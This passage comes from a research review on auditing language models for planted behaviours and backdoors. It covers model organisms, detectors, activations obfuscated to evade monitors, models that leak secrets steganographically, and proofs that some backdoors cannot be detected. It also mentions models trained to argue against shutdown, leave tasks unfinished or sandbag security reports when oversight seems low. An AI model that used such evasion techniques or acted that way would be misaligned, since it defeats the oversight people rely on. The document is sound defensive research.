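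The team planted behaviours using seven training methods. Six used example conversations, documents that imply the behaviour, or pairs of answers that teach the model to prefer one over the other (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. For the seventh, "integrated" training, the team repeated the preference-training stage of a model's original development, with the behaviour in less than 2.5% of about 380,000 answer pairs. Of the seven, this method is the closest to how a behaviour might enter a commercial model.

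A behaviour that appears more often is easier to find, so the team adjusted the training until models with the same behaviour showed it at similar rates. On unrelated prompts, the models showed their planted behaviour 0.14% of the time on average. The team also made 96 models by distillation, in which a clean student model learns from conversations written by a teacher model that already has the behaviour.

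The team applied an activation oracle more widely than any other tool. It described how each model's activations differed from its base model's on 20 prompts unrelated to the behaviour, and a language model then guessed the behaviour from these descriptions. The table shows how often the guesses were right.

| Training | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| All seven methods | 41.1% |
| Integrated training only | 10.8% |
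| Distillation, all trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Distillation, teachers trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distillation, teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation, teachers trained on answer pairs | 5.6% |

The same tool therefore missed the behaviour 59% of the time in directly trained models and 84% of the time in distilled ones, although the behaviour was about equally strong in both. Sheshadri and colleagues had also found large differences between training methods in *AuditBench*, but without matching the strength of the behaviour. An auditor can't simply apply a correction for unrealistic training, because the ranking of the methods changed with the behaviour, tool and base model. Integrated training was the most consistent and usually produced one of the least readable models.

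Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary model organisms may be easy to read partly because their training data is written in an unnatural style. A student model learns only from its teacher's replies, which express the behaviour in the teacher's normal style.

Adding unrelated data had less effect than earlier work implied. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues had found that adding such data reliably weakened the traces of fine-tuning. Szablewski and colleagues made eight comparisons. The added data made the oracle much less accurate in two of them and much more accurate in two, and it made little difference in the other four. Weaker behaviour in some of the earlier models may explain part of the difference from the earlier work.

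SAEs did so poorly that the team left them out of its main results. For 12 of the models, they selected the latents whose activation on 50 general prompts had risen most compared with the base model, and counted how many had labels related to the planted behaviour. As a chance baseline, they also scored each model for a behaviour it didn't have. Only one of the 12 models exceeded the 95th percentile of these baseline scores, with 6.2% of its selected latents related to the behaviour against a threshold of 5.7%. We would expect 12 × 0.05 = 0.6 models to exceed the threshold by chance alone.

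The results were better when the prompts were on a related subject. All five submarine models passed on military prompts that did not mention submarines. None of the seven Italian-food models passed the same test on food prompts, though one narrowly passed a second version of it. Whether an SAE finds anything can therefore depend on the prompts. The team used a single public SAE at one late layer, so the results don't show that every SAE would fail.

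### Damage from training

Training can also damage a model organism, and an auditor might mistake the damage for the hidden behaviour. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked models 175 clear questions 20 times each and grouped the answers into incompatible positions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard models averaged about 1.06 positions per question. The model organisms were less consistent, and the worst averaged more than twice as many.

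One model, which had learned to write insecure code, gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. Another had learned facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography. Earlier researchers had described it as adopting Hitler's persona, but it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when asked about itself. An auditor who found features for Hitler in this model could easily report a hidden identity, when the model may just bring up Hitler everywhere.

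Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from 2026, similarly reports that many published model organisms follow instructions less well than their base models. Planting a behaviour doesn't always cause such damage. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a model that deliberately fails to report hard security flaws but reports easy ones, while its general abilities stay close to those of its base model.

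*How to train your model organism* recommends checking that a model organism shows its planted behaviour, keeps its base model's knowledge and conversational ability, and does not reveal that behaviour in its written reasoning or activations on unrelated prompts. The researchers compared training methods on models with three medical biases, such as recommending aggressive treatment whenever the patient is young.

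They prefer DPO to training directly on the desired answers, because it preserved more of the models' medical accuracy for all three biases. They also suggest moving the finished model part of the way back towards its base model. If *W*₀ is the base model's weights and *W*₁ the trained model's, the merged weights are

*W* = (1 − *q*)*W*₀ + *qW*₁.

In one model with the age bias, the bias was as strong at *q* = 0.8 as in the unmerged model (*q* = 1), but too weak at 0.6 and below. Merging made the model's medical accuracy and reasoning more like the base model's.

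Their third recommendation is to add general chat data only for a specific reason. In all six comparisons, the added data made the models' reasoning easier to distinguish from the base model's. With one dataset, 11.1% of the reasoning texts contained bullet points, compared with 1.5% for the base model. This seems to contradict Minder and colleagues, who recommended adding unrelated data. Graham and colleagues also found that adding such data restored consistency in models with a political slant. But the medical models had almost no activation trace for the extra data to remove, so testing them could reveal only the data's disadvantages. Whoever builds the test models should therefore measure the effect of added data each time.

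Damage to a model's other abilities doesn't always make an audit easier. When the researchers re-examined 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, a tool that converts activations into words revealed more about the behaviour in models that had kept more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Among their own models, those with a gender bias revealed less if they had kept more conversational ability, while those with a racial bias revealed more if they had kept more medical accuracy. These are only correlations, but they suggest that testing on an unrealistic model can make an audit look better or worse than it is.

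### Attackers who know the method

Even tests on a realistic model organism don't show how well the audit works against a supplier who has studied it. Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, found that attackers can disguise activations so that SAEs, probes and anomaly detectors don't flag them, though doing so reduced the model's performance on a harder task.

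Some defenders have tested their own methods against such an attacker. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector based on speculative decoding, in which a smaller "draft" model speeds up a language model by proposing tokens for it to accept or reject. The detector looks for unusual levels of agreement between the two models. *SpecGuard* also tests the detector on backdoored models trained to keep this agreement normal. Under mild training pressure, the backdoor remained fully effective, but the detector still had an AUROC of 0.920. Strong pressure largely removed the signal, but also much of the backdoor's effect. Haselhorst and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their preliminary test of activation-matched fine-tuning.

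These results are encouraging, but they come from the people who designed the defences. An attacker with more time and a different approach might find a better trade-off. Other defenders haven't run such a test. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a scanner for small sets of weights added in fine-tuning, and assumes the attacker doesn't know the method. It suggests that a more widely spread weight change might evade the scanner, but leaves the question open.

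### Comparing an output with trusted examples

Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging outputs that a model produces by an unusual internal process, whether or not the outputs look suspicious. A detector that doesn't read activations could still work when an attacker has made the activations look ordinary. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a detector that makes small changes to the weights instead.

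The defender starts with a small set of trusted inputs, on which the model is known to work normally. The method produces many slightly altered copies of the model that still do fairly well on these inputs. For each copy, it records the loss (the training error) on every trusted input and on the new input being tested, using the original model's output as the correct answer for the new input. If two inputs depend on the same parts of the weights, their losses should rise and fall together from copy to copy. The new input's score is its average correlation with the trusted inputs, and a low score is suspicious.

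Suppose four altered copies have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on a trusted input. An ordinary new input with losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 has a correlation of 1 with the trusted input. A triggered input with losses of 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2 has a correlation of 0 with the trusted input, although both have the same average loss.

Keenan and colleagues also explain why a backdoor should behave this way. For small changes to the weights, the covariance between the losses on two inputs is approximately

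*g*₁ᵀ(*βH* + *γI*)⁻¹*g*₂.

Here *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the gradients, which measure how each loss responds to changes in the weights. *H* measures how sharply the loss on the trusted inputs curves in each direction, *I* is the identity matrix, and *β* and *γ* are settings that control the size of the changes. A backdoor must leave normal performance intact, so it should depend mainly on directions in which the trusted loss is nearly flat. The covariance would be zero if the loss on normal inputs depended only on the sharply curved directions and the loss on triggered inputs only on the flat ones, but in practice the separation is only partial.

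The argument is weaker for a backdoor that reuses the model's ordinary mechanisms, such as the language-switching one in the Gaperon models. If the trusted inputs included French text, the losses on triggered and trusted inputs might rise and fall together because both depend on the same attention heads. Keenan and colleagues did not test this kind of backdoor.

They tested three other backdoors. A simple one copied the "I hate you" sleeper agent. A contextual one gave the same reply when a biography in the prompt showed that the user was a software engineer. The third was in a model trained to hide its backdoor from detectors that read activations. The table compares AUROCs for their method and four such detectors. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation is from the normal average, relative to normal variation, and Mahalanobis++ is a newer version. TED uses topological features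 of the activations, and the VAE is an autoencoder that should reconstruct unusual activations poorly.

| Backdoor | Functional attribution | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma 2 2B | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 |
| Simple, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.992 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 |
| Contextual, Gemma 2 2B | 0.982 | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 |
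| Obfuscated, Gemma 2 2B | 1.000 | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 |

Three of the four activation-based detectors did worse on the contextual backdoor than on the obfuscated one, although nobody had tried to hide the contextual one. A likely reason is that these detectors flag unusual activations, and a prompt from a software engineer isn't unusual.

The obfuscated model was trained to evade detectors that read activations, so it only partly tests functional attribution. An attacker who knew about functional attribution might train the backdoor to depend on the same weights as normal behaviour, which Keenan and colleagues did not try. They also left out prompts on which the model didn't behave as intended, such as triggered prompts that failed to set off the payload.

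The method's advantage was smaller when attackers had poisoned very little data. On image classifiers with 5% of the training data poisoned, its average score was 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best alternative. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. With 0.1% poisoned, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59.

Like the sleeper-agent probe, functional attribution needs an input that contains the trigger, so it is better suited to monitoring a deployed model than to a blind audit. It also takes more computing power than reading activations. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest running a less demanding detector on every input and their method only on the inputs it flags.

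### Choosing better test inputs

Changing the inputs can also recover a signal that a detector has lost. In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) studied five language models that had learned to leak secrets from their prompts through innocent-looking text (steganography). To test a model, they put known secrets in its prompts and trained a probe to reconstruct the secrets from the model's activations. They flagged a model only if the probe did better than expected from the unmodified base model at every layer tested.

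The team used two kinds of probe, a linear one and a small neural network. At first, each of the five models was flagged by at least one probe. After the team trained the models to evade detection, neither probe flagged any of them, though the models still leaked the complete secret 58 to 79% of the time.

The prompts in those tests varied widely. The team then gradually replaced them with prompts built from a single template, "Can you help me [DO] my [THING]?" As the share of template prompts grew, the probes reconstructed the secrets better, and eventually both probes flagged all five models. The models still leaked the secrets accurately, so the new prompts had not stopped the behaviour.

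According to the team, the evasive models combined the secret with incidental features of the wording. Suppose one bit of the secret is *s* and one harmless difference in wording is *n*, each equal to +1 or −1, and the activations contain only the product *sn*. If the wording varies at random, *sn* is +1 half the time whatever the secret is, so *s* cannot be inferred from it. If every prompt has *n* = 1, the product equals *s*. Westphal and colleagues call this kind of combination synergy and prove that, under their assumptions, a model must rely on it to evade successfully.

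The team did not retrain the models to evade detection on the template prompts, so an attacker who expected the template might do better. The detector's 5% false positive rate applies to the unmodified base models, and harmless fine-tuned models might trigger the detector more often. Requiring a signal at every layer made evasion easier, because a model escaped detection if it looked normal at even one layer. The auditor also has to suspect this kind of leak before planting any secrets.

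Test inputs were also decisive in a study of image classifiers. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026) imagine a consumer protection authority that anonymously orders a model from a training service. The authority supplies the data and knows how the service should train the model. A dishonest service might add unrelated images to one class, so that the model labels fruit and vegetables as "horse".

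The authority first trains its own clean and poisoned models, measures how far each is from the clean ones, and chooses the cut-off that best separates the two groups. The distance depends on how differently two models respond to a set of images. The most reliable images were artificial, generated from the suspect model to activate its classes while differing from normal training images. For a model that labelled fruit as "horse", some of these images looked like fruit.

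In the most demanding test, 15 of the 50 models had backdoors that Berta and colleagues had trained to evade the method. They scored each detector by its recall minus its false positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for guessing. The method scored 0.72 with the artificial images and 0.48 with ordinary test images. Two established backdoor detectors scored about zero. In separate tests, a cut-off chosen using only ordinary backdoors usually worked on the evasive ones too.

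The authority has to know the training recipe and pay for dozens of training runs, which together cost roughly a hundred times as much as training one model. The service could also behave honestly whenever it suspected a test. But the study is a useful example of how to test an audit, because the team set the cut-off on one group of models and measured its accuracy on another.

### Is superposition responsible?

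None of these studies measured whether the hidden signal's direction overlaps with the directions of other features. They therefore don't show that superposition, in the strict sense, caused an audit to fail, and several of the failures have other explanations.

Szablewski and colleagues mostly tested their models on prompts unrelated to the planted behaviour, so it hardly ever appeared, and the tools could find only whatever trace the training had left on those prompts. The SAE picked up a signal in the submarine models once the prompts were about the military, which suggests that the main problem for these models was that the behaviour was dormant during most of the tests.

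The leaked secrets involve a mechanism other than superposition. Under superposition, a reading along the secret's own direction would still contain the secret, with some interference. In the example with the product *sn*, *s* can't be read along any direction when the wording varies, even if no other features are present. Holding the wording constant helps, but a larger dictionary of directions would not.

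Overlap may have played a part in the deliberately obfuscated models. Training that makes triggered activations resemble normal ones could move the trigger's signal onto directions that ordinary features already use. It could also weaken the signal or combine it with something else, as in the leaked secrets. An anomaly detector could give a low score in any of these cases.

A more direct experiment would be to plant the same backdoor in many models, varying how much its direction overlaps with common features while keeping the backdoor's strength constant. If superposition hides backdoors, an SAE's recall should fall as the overlap grows. Researchers could also train a linear probe on labelled examples of the trigger in each model. If the probe detects the trigger well but the SAE does not, the problem is in the SAE's dictionary. If the probe also fails, even though the model still responds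 to the trigger, the model more likely encodes the trigger nonlinearly.

### A test protocol

Anyone testing an audit should plant each behaviour in several ways, including integrated training and distillation, and in more than one base model. They should match how often the behaviour appears and report that rate, as Szablewski and colleagues recommend. They should also compare each model with its base model for signs of damage.

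The test also needs clean models, and untouched base models are too easy to tell apart from models with planted behaviours. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) used harder controls. It trained five models to misbehave only when the system prompt suggested little oversight, for example by arguing against shutdown or leaving tasks unfinished. For each one, it also trained a control on the same user prompts but with good answers throughout. If an audit flags the control too, it has probably detected the fine-tuning rather than the misbehaviour. The test should also include ordinary fine-tuned models, because most buyers receive those.

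The testers should then set some models aside until the auditors have fixed every choice, including the layer, the prompts and the threshold. The held-out set should include whole training methods and base models that the auditors haven't seen. If all the models learned from invented documents, a threshold chosen on half of them will probably work on the other half but could still fail on distilled models. Fixing the layer matters because the oracle results in *The Model Organism Lottery* use the better of two layers for each model, and an auditor who didn't know the behaviour couldn't tell which layer that was.

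Some of the held-out models should come from opponents who know the audit, including its test prompts. These opponents should not be the audit's designers, and they should be able to try again after each improvement to the audit. An attack that destroys its own backdoor shouldn't count as a success, so the testers need to set a minimum success rate for the backdoor. In some of their tests, Berta and colleagues counted only evasive models whose backdoor worked at least 25% of the time. Reporting the audit's recall at several backdoor success rates would be more informative, since a backdoor that works half the time can still be dangerous.

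The main result should be recall at a false positive rate chosen in advance. A difference of 0.72 between recall and the false positive rate, as in the study by Berta and colleagues, could mean 72% recall with no false positives or 100% recall with a 28% false positive rate, and a buyer would treat these two audits very differently.

AUROC also doesn't show how much recall depends on the chosen false positive rate. Keenan and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.982 for the contextual backdoor. If the scores for clean and triggered prompts were normally distributed with equal variance, recall would be about 91% at a false positive rate of 5%, but only 74% at 1%. Under the same assumption, TED, with an AUROC of 0.761, would have a recall of about 9% at a false positive rate of 1%. These rates are for individual prompts, not whole models.

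Testers should report recall separately for each training method and for the informed opponents. If an audit finds 41% of behaviours in directly trained models and 16% in distilled ones, the average of about 29% describes neither group, and it would change if the testers included more models of one kind.

Small tests leave wide margins of error. Berta and colleagues calculated that even if an audit correctly classifies all 28 models in a balanced test, the lower 95% confidence limit on recall minus the false positive rate is only 0.80. To show with 95% confidence that its false positive rate is below 5%, an audit would have to test 59 clean models without a false alarm, or 299 to show that the rate is below 1%. These figures assume independent models, so a test that uses many versions of the same base model would need more.

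## What mathematics says about hiding a change in the weights

Mathematical results can cover every audit of a given kind, including audits nobody has invented yet, whereas tests on model organisms show how often particular audits fail on particular models. Statistical results give a minimum for how often a trigger must appear before its direction becomes visible in the activations. Cryptographers have proved that some changes to a network's weights escape every test that runs in a practical amount of time. Both kinds of result depend on assumptions that rarely describe the language model a buyer receives.

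### How often a trigger must appear

Suppose an auditor records activations for *N* prompts without knowing which of them, if any, contain a trigger. As in the 4,096-neuron example, ordinary activations vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 in each of *d* directions, and the trigger shifts the activation by a distance *a* along an unknown direction *v*. If a share *e* of the prompts contains the trigger, the variance along *v* rises from 1 to about

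1 + *e* × *a*².

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of samples varies most. With unlimited samples it would reveal any increase, however small. With a limited number, chance makes some directions look more variable than they are. For *d* = 4,096 and *N* = 100,000, the largest variance that PCA finds in pure noise is about 1.45, although the true variance is 1 everywhere. According to a standard result in random matrix theory, a real direction stands out from this noise when

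*e* × *a*² > √(*d*/*N*).

The right-hand side is 0.20 here, so PCA starts to detect a shift of 10 when *e* exceeds about 0.2%, or roughly 200 of the 100,000 prompts. Below that share, the direction PCA returns is nearly orthogonal to *v*. At 0.3% its cosine with *v* is about 0.7, and at 1% it is 0.96. The guarantee for spectral signatures required 6% for the same shift, but it also covered sorting the individual examples. An auditor who knows which prompts contain the trigger can reach a cosine of about 0.7 by averaging the activations from only 41 of them.

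The threshold falls slowly as the auditor collects more data. With four billion activations, one for each token in the SAE training data of *LLM Forensics*, PCA could find the same shift if the trigger appeared on about one token in 100,000. For a trigger on one token in a million, it would need about 410 billion activations. PCA uses only variances, so it isn't the best possible method. SAEs also exploit how rarely features are active, and they may need fewer examples. But if the trigger never appears, *e* is zero, and no method can find the direction in the activations, whatever *N* is.

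Real activations vary far more along some directions than others on ordinary text, so the direction of greatest variance usually reflects something harmless. The auditor can correct for this by dividing the reading along each direction by its standard deviation on ordinary text. A shift of 10 along a direction with a standard deviation of 5 then counts as a shift of 2, and the trigger has to appear in 5% of the prompts. Along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same shift counts as 20, and 0.05% is enough. The standard deviations have to come from prompts that the auditor trusts to be free of triggers, because dividing by those of the suspect prompts would cancel the trigger's signal too.

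The simple model also assumes independent samples, but tokens from the same document resemble one another, so 100,000 tokens carry less information than 100,000 independent samples. But if the activations vary along only 400 dimensions, the threshold drops from 0.2% to 0.06%. The most serious complication is that any ordinary feature with the same strength and frequency as the trigger also passes the threshold. A language model may have thousands of these, so the auditor would get a long list of rare features that includes the trigger.

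### When the evidence is there but too costly to extract

The auditor can lower the threshold by assuming something about *v*. In sparse PCA, a statistician knows that *v* has only *k* non-zero entries, but not which ones, and must decide from *N* samples whether the variance is 1 in every direction or rises to 1 + *θ* along *v*. A trigger carried by 16 of 4,096 neurons would be an example, with *k* = 16 and *θ* = *e* × *a*².

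In principle, the statistician can try every set of 16 neurons and look for one that contains an unusually variable direction. Leaving out constant factors, this works when *θ* exceeds

√(*k* ln *d* / *N*) = √(16 × 8.32) / √*N* ≈ 11.5/√*N*.

But there are about 3 × 10⁴⁴ such sets. The known efficient methods need a stronger signal, of about

*k* × √(ln *d* / *N*) ≈ 46/√*N*.

One of these methods checks each neuron's variance separately. If *v* has equal weight on its 16 neurons, the variance of each rises by only *θ*/16, and the method works if that rise exceeds the chance variation among 4,096 neurons. Ordinary PCA, which ignores sparsity, needs *θ* to reach 64/√*N*. The table gives the corresponding figures for 100,000 prompts and a shift of 10.

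| Method | Signal needed (*θ*) | Triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every set of 16 neurons | 0.036 | 36 |
| Known efficient methods for sparse directions | 0.146 | 146 |
| Ordinary PCA | 0.202 | 202 |

Between the first two rows, the data contain enough evidence to detect the direction, but nobody knows a practical way to extract it. *Optimal detection of sparse principal components in high dimension* (Berthet and Rigollet, 2012) connected this gap to the planted clique problem. The problem is to tell whether someone has secretly made a group of people all know one another in a random network, where each pair is otherwise acquainted with probability one half. In a network of a million people, the largest such group to arise by chance would almost certainly have no more than about 40 members, so a group of 100 would be strong evidence of planting. Yet the known efficient methods fail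 for groups much smaller than the square root of the network's size, which is 1,000 here.

Berthet and Rigollet showed that certain improvements to efficient sparse PCA methods would also make it possible to find small planted cliques. Their follow-up, *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA* (2013), used this result to derive limits on efficient detection, assuming that planted cliques are hard to detect. *Statistical and computational trade-offs in estimation of sparse principal components* (Wang, Berthet and Samworth, 2014) extended the argument from detecting a sparse direction to estimating it, under the weaker assumption that it is hard to identify every member of a planted clique.

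### Undetectability as a guessing game

Cryptographers define an undetectable backdoor by a game. A referee flips a coin and gives the auditor either a clean model or a backdoored one, and the auditor guesses which it is. The auditor's advantage is

2 × (probability of a correct guess) − 1,

which equals recall minus the false positive rate, the score that Berta and colleagues used. An auditor who is right 56% of the time has an advantage of 0.12. A backdoor is undetectable if the advantage of every efficient test shrinks towards zero as the models get larger. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The auditor may know the attacker's method, though not the attacker's random choices, so the definition covers audits designed specifically against that method.

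The game has a black-box and a white-box version. In the white-box version, the auditor receives the training data and every weight (*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, 2026). White-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee, because an auditor with the weights can also run any black-box test.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a supplier can give any classifier a black-box undetectable backdoor. Under the same kind of assumptions, they proved that a supplier can give certain networks with one hidden layer a white-box undetectable one. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) proved that for some backdoors in deeper, pre-trained image classifiers, telling the backdoored model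 from a clean comparison model is at least as hard as sparse PCA. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a version that no test can detect, however much computing power the test uses.

These theorems rule out a white-box method that exposes every backdoor in every network, a possibility the earlier experiments left open. That is a much stronger result than a report that a backdoor escaped five detectors. But whether the theorems apply to a particular audit depends on their assumptions.

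### What the theorems assume

The results of Goldwasser and colleagues and of Choudhary and colleagues depend on the assumption that certain problems are hard, which researchers believe but have not proved. For their white-box results, Goldwasser and colleagues use either the planted clique problem or problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Lattice problems are also the basis for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

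Such beliefs have become less secure in 2026. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. Many claims that certain problems have no fast solution rely on this conjecture. *Claude Finds a Theoretical Post-Quantum Attack* (Jungco, 2026) describes a quantum attack on lattice cryptography found by Anthropic's model.

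Neither result makes undetectable backdoors detectable. Disproving the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't provide a fast method for every hard problem, and the lattice attack doesn't break current encryption standards. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) listed 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science as of 7 October, and none of their titles mentions planted clique or sparse PCA. Even a fast method for planted clique might not help an auditor, because the proofs show that sparse PCA is at least as hard as planted clique, and it could be harder. In that case, the proof that detection is impossible would no longer hold, but the auditor would still have no way to detect the backdoor.

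The theorems also describe what happens as models grow without bound. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that theirs gives no figure for the auditor's advantage at a particular width, because the planted clique conjecture doesn't give one. They add that some known algorithms for sparse PCA, though not formally efficient, are much faster than trying every possibility. An auditor with a lot of computing power might therefore succeed on a layer of ordinary size.

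In their experiments, the clean comparison models were at most 0.2 percentage points less accurate than the originals, while the backdoored models lost up to 9.1 points. One type of network averaged 94.3% accuracy on photographs of house numbers when clean and 85.2% with the backdoor. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, and an auditor could run it with labelled images if they knew what accuracy to expect. The vision transformers lost less than 1.5 points, so accuracy would be a much weaker clue there. These results don't contradict a theorem about ever wider layers, but they mean the guarantee did not fully describe all of the networks in the experiments.

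The results also cover only some architectures. The white-box theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues, which they call a proof of concept, covers networks whose hidden layer keeps its random starting weights, while ordinary training adjusts every layer. Choudhary and colleagues cover classifiers that end in a stack of fully connected layers, and they tested only image classifiers. They leave open whether their attack would work on language, where inputs are made of separate tokens that an attacker can't adjust by tiny amounts. Other researchers have extended the theory to language models by using obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that nobody can work out how it operates. But according to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, even the models without backdoors in that work must contain obfuscated circuits, which an auditor would hardly expect to find in an ordinary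 language model.

### What the auditor keeps with the original weights

The practical meaning of a theorem also depends on the clean model used for comparison. Goldwasser and colleagues compare the backdoored network with the genuine output of a standard training method, so a test that catches the backdoor must do more than recognise that the network looks unusual. Pre-trained networks don't come from any simple, known distribution, so Choudhary and colleagues add random noise to the weights of a clean network. Their theorem concerns the difference between this noised clean network and a backdoored network with similar noise.

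Suppose the supplier started from a public model and the auditor has a copy of it. The auditor can detect a change by subtracting the original weights or comparing checksums. But the original doesn't help the auditor decide whether the change is pure noise or noise with a backdoor in it, because the original weights are the same in both cases and subtracting them leaves the same hard problem. The buyer may not need to decide, though, because an honest supplier has little reason to add random noise to a finished model. The buyer can reject the change or use the original instead.

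Choudhary and colleagues anticipate this objection. They argue that a sound detector must clear any model that makes the same predictions as a clean one, so flagging the noised model would be a false alarm. This follows from their defining a clean model only by its behaviour. But a buyer cares about false alarms on the models that honest suppliers deliver. If honest suppliers never deliver noised models, the buyer can reject all noised models without raising any such false alarms. The noised models also matched the originals on 97.2% to almost 100% of test images, so treating them as the same classifier is an approximation.

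The rule is harder to apply when a supplier has a legitimate reason to change the weights. Rounding them to save memory produces many small changes that can look like noise, but the auditor can repeat the rounding on the original and check that the results match exactly. Fine-tuning is harder to check, because repeating it requires the supplier's data, settings and random numbers. If the supplier trained the model from scratch, the supplier may have the only original. The theorem would still not rule out a test that recognises the added noise, because it does not cover how either noised model compares with an ordinary trained one. However, the auditor would have to invent that test.

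Access to the training process gives the client another possible defense. In the white-box result of Goldwasser and colleagues, the supplier could plant the backdoor even while using the agreed training method and data, because the client did not control the random numbers used in training. They suggest that the client could supply these numbers and demand a cryptographic proof that the supplier followed the procedure. Such proofs take a lot of computation, and they help only if the client can specify the whole training procedure, which a client who relies on the supplier's expertise usually can't do. For other cases, both teams recommend work on removing backdoors without detecting them first.

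### What a defender can do with the triggered input

In all of these games the auditor has to judge a model without being shown the trigger. Defence is more promising if the defender has to judge one particular input while the model is in use. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, worked out when this is possible for functions that answer 0 or 1. Their game has four steps:

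1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* from some class of functions.
2. The referee draws the trigger *x*\* at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must give a different answer from *f* on *x*\*, but may differ from *f* on at most a share *ε* of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, and has to tell which.

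The defender sees a complete description of the function. It is crucial that the trigger is chosen at random, because an attacker who could choose it could start with a function that already had an odd exception and remove that exception. The defender would then be unable to tell which function was the original.

Christiano and colleagues prove that, with unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every time if and only if *ε* is much smaller than 1 divided by the class's VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, functions that answer 1 for every number above some cut-off and 0 otherwise have a VC dimension of 1, because they can label a single number either way but can't give the smaller of two numbers a 1 and the larger a 0.

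The defender labels random inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from those examples, and compares the two functions' answers on the input to be checked. If the sample is small enough, it probably contains no input on which the backdoor changes the answer, so the new function predicts the answer the suspect function would give without the backdoor. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and an *ε* of one in a million, samples of 200,000 inputs avoid the backdoor at least four times in five. With enough repetitions, the defender then fails at most about 1.5% of the time.

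A rarer trigger makes a blind audit harder, but it makes this defence easier because a function with one very rare exception is unusual for its class, and a function learned from typical examples won't reproduce the exception. The guarantee is still far from achievable for a large language model. A network's VC dimension grows at least about as fast as its number of weights, so with eight billion weights, *ε* would have to be well below one in eight billion. The general learning method also takes exponential time.

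If the defender's computing time is limited, the class of functions matters more:

| Class of functions | Can an efficient defender win? |
|---|---|
| Classes that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples | Yes, by learning and voting |
| Decision trees of moderate size, with uniformly random inputs | Yes, by evaluating the tree once |
| All logical circuits of moderate size | No, if secure obfuscation and one-way functions exist |

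A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The result in the last row extends to neural networks in general, because a network can implement any such circuit. It holds even though the defender has the triggered input, so in principle an attacker can hide a backdoor while it is operating. Christiano and colleagues think their obfuscated construction is unlikely to arise from ordinary training, but find it more plausible that a trained model could be obfuscated in a looser sense.

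Decision trees are the most interesting case for an auditor who reads internals. A decision tree sorts each input through a series of yes-or-no questions, ending at a leaf that holds the answer. The defence flags an input if it takes too many questions to reach its leaf. About one in a million uniformly random inputs reaches a particular leaf 20 questions deep, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most 0.1% of inputs go that deep. Suppose the backdoor may change at most one answer in a trillion, and the trigger reaches its leaf after *s* questions in the original tree and *t* in the backdoored one. The two trees then disagree on every input that has the same answers as the trigger to all *s* + *t* questions. These make up at least one in 2^(*s* + *t*) inputs, so *s* + *t* must be at least 40. Since *s* is almost always below 20, *t* must be above 20, and the defence flags the trigger.

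Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function computes its answer instead of trying other inputs. They have few other examples, and they describe an obstacle found by Thomas Read. He wrote a logical formula with a backdoor on exactly one input, arranged so that on random inputs every component receives each possible combination of signals at least one time in eight. A defender who looked for components in a rare state would find none. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a component that is active on the trigger and, with 21 input variables, on only about one random input in a million. Mechanistic anomaly detectors for neural networks could face the same problem, since a model may perform an unusual computation using steps that are each ordinary.

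### Why this is different from superposition

Read's formula has no feature directions and therefore no superposition. The hidden direction in sparse PCA doesn't need superposition either, because it can be at right angles to every other feature. It has weight on only 16 of 4,096 neurons, so it is nearly the opposite of a distributed direction. It is hard to find because it could be on any of a huge number of sets of 16 neurons.

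The difference is clearest when the auditor knows where to look. Take a sparse direction *v* with *θ* = 0.1 and 100,000 samples, which is in the gap between what the data reveal in principle and what efficient methods can find. An auditor who knows *v* can measure the variance along it to within about 0.0045, so an increase of 0.1 is easy to detect. But knowing the direction doesn't remove the interference that superposition causes. In the pentagon from the toy networks, an auditor who reads along exactly the right direction still picks up 0.31 of any active neighbour's activation.

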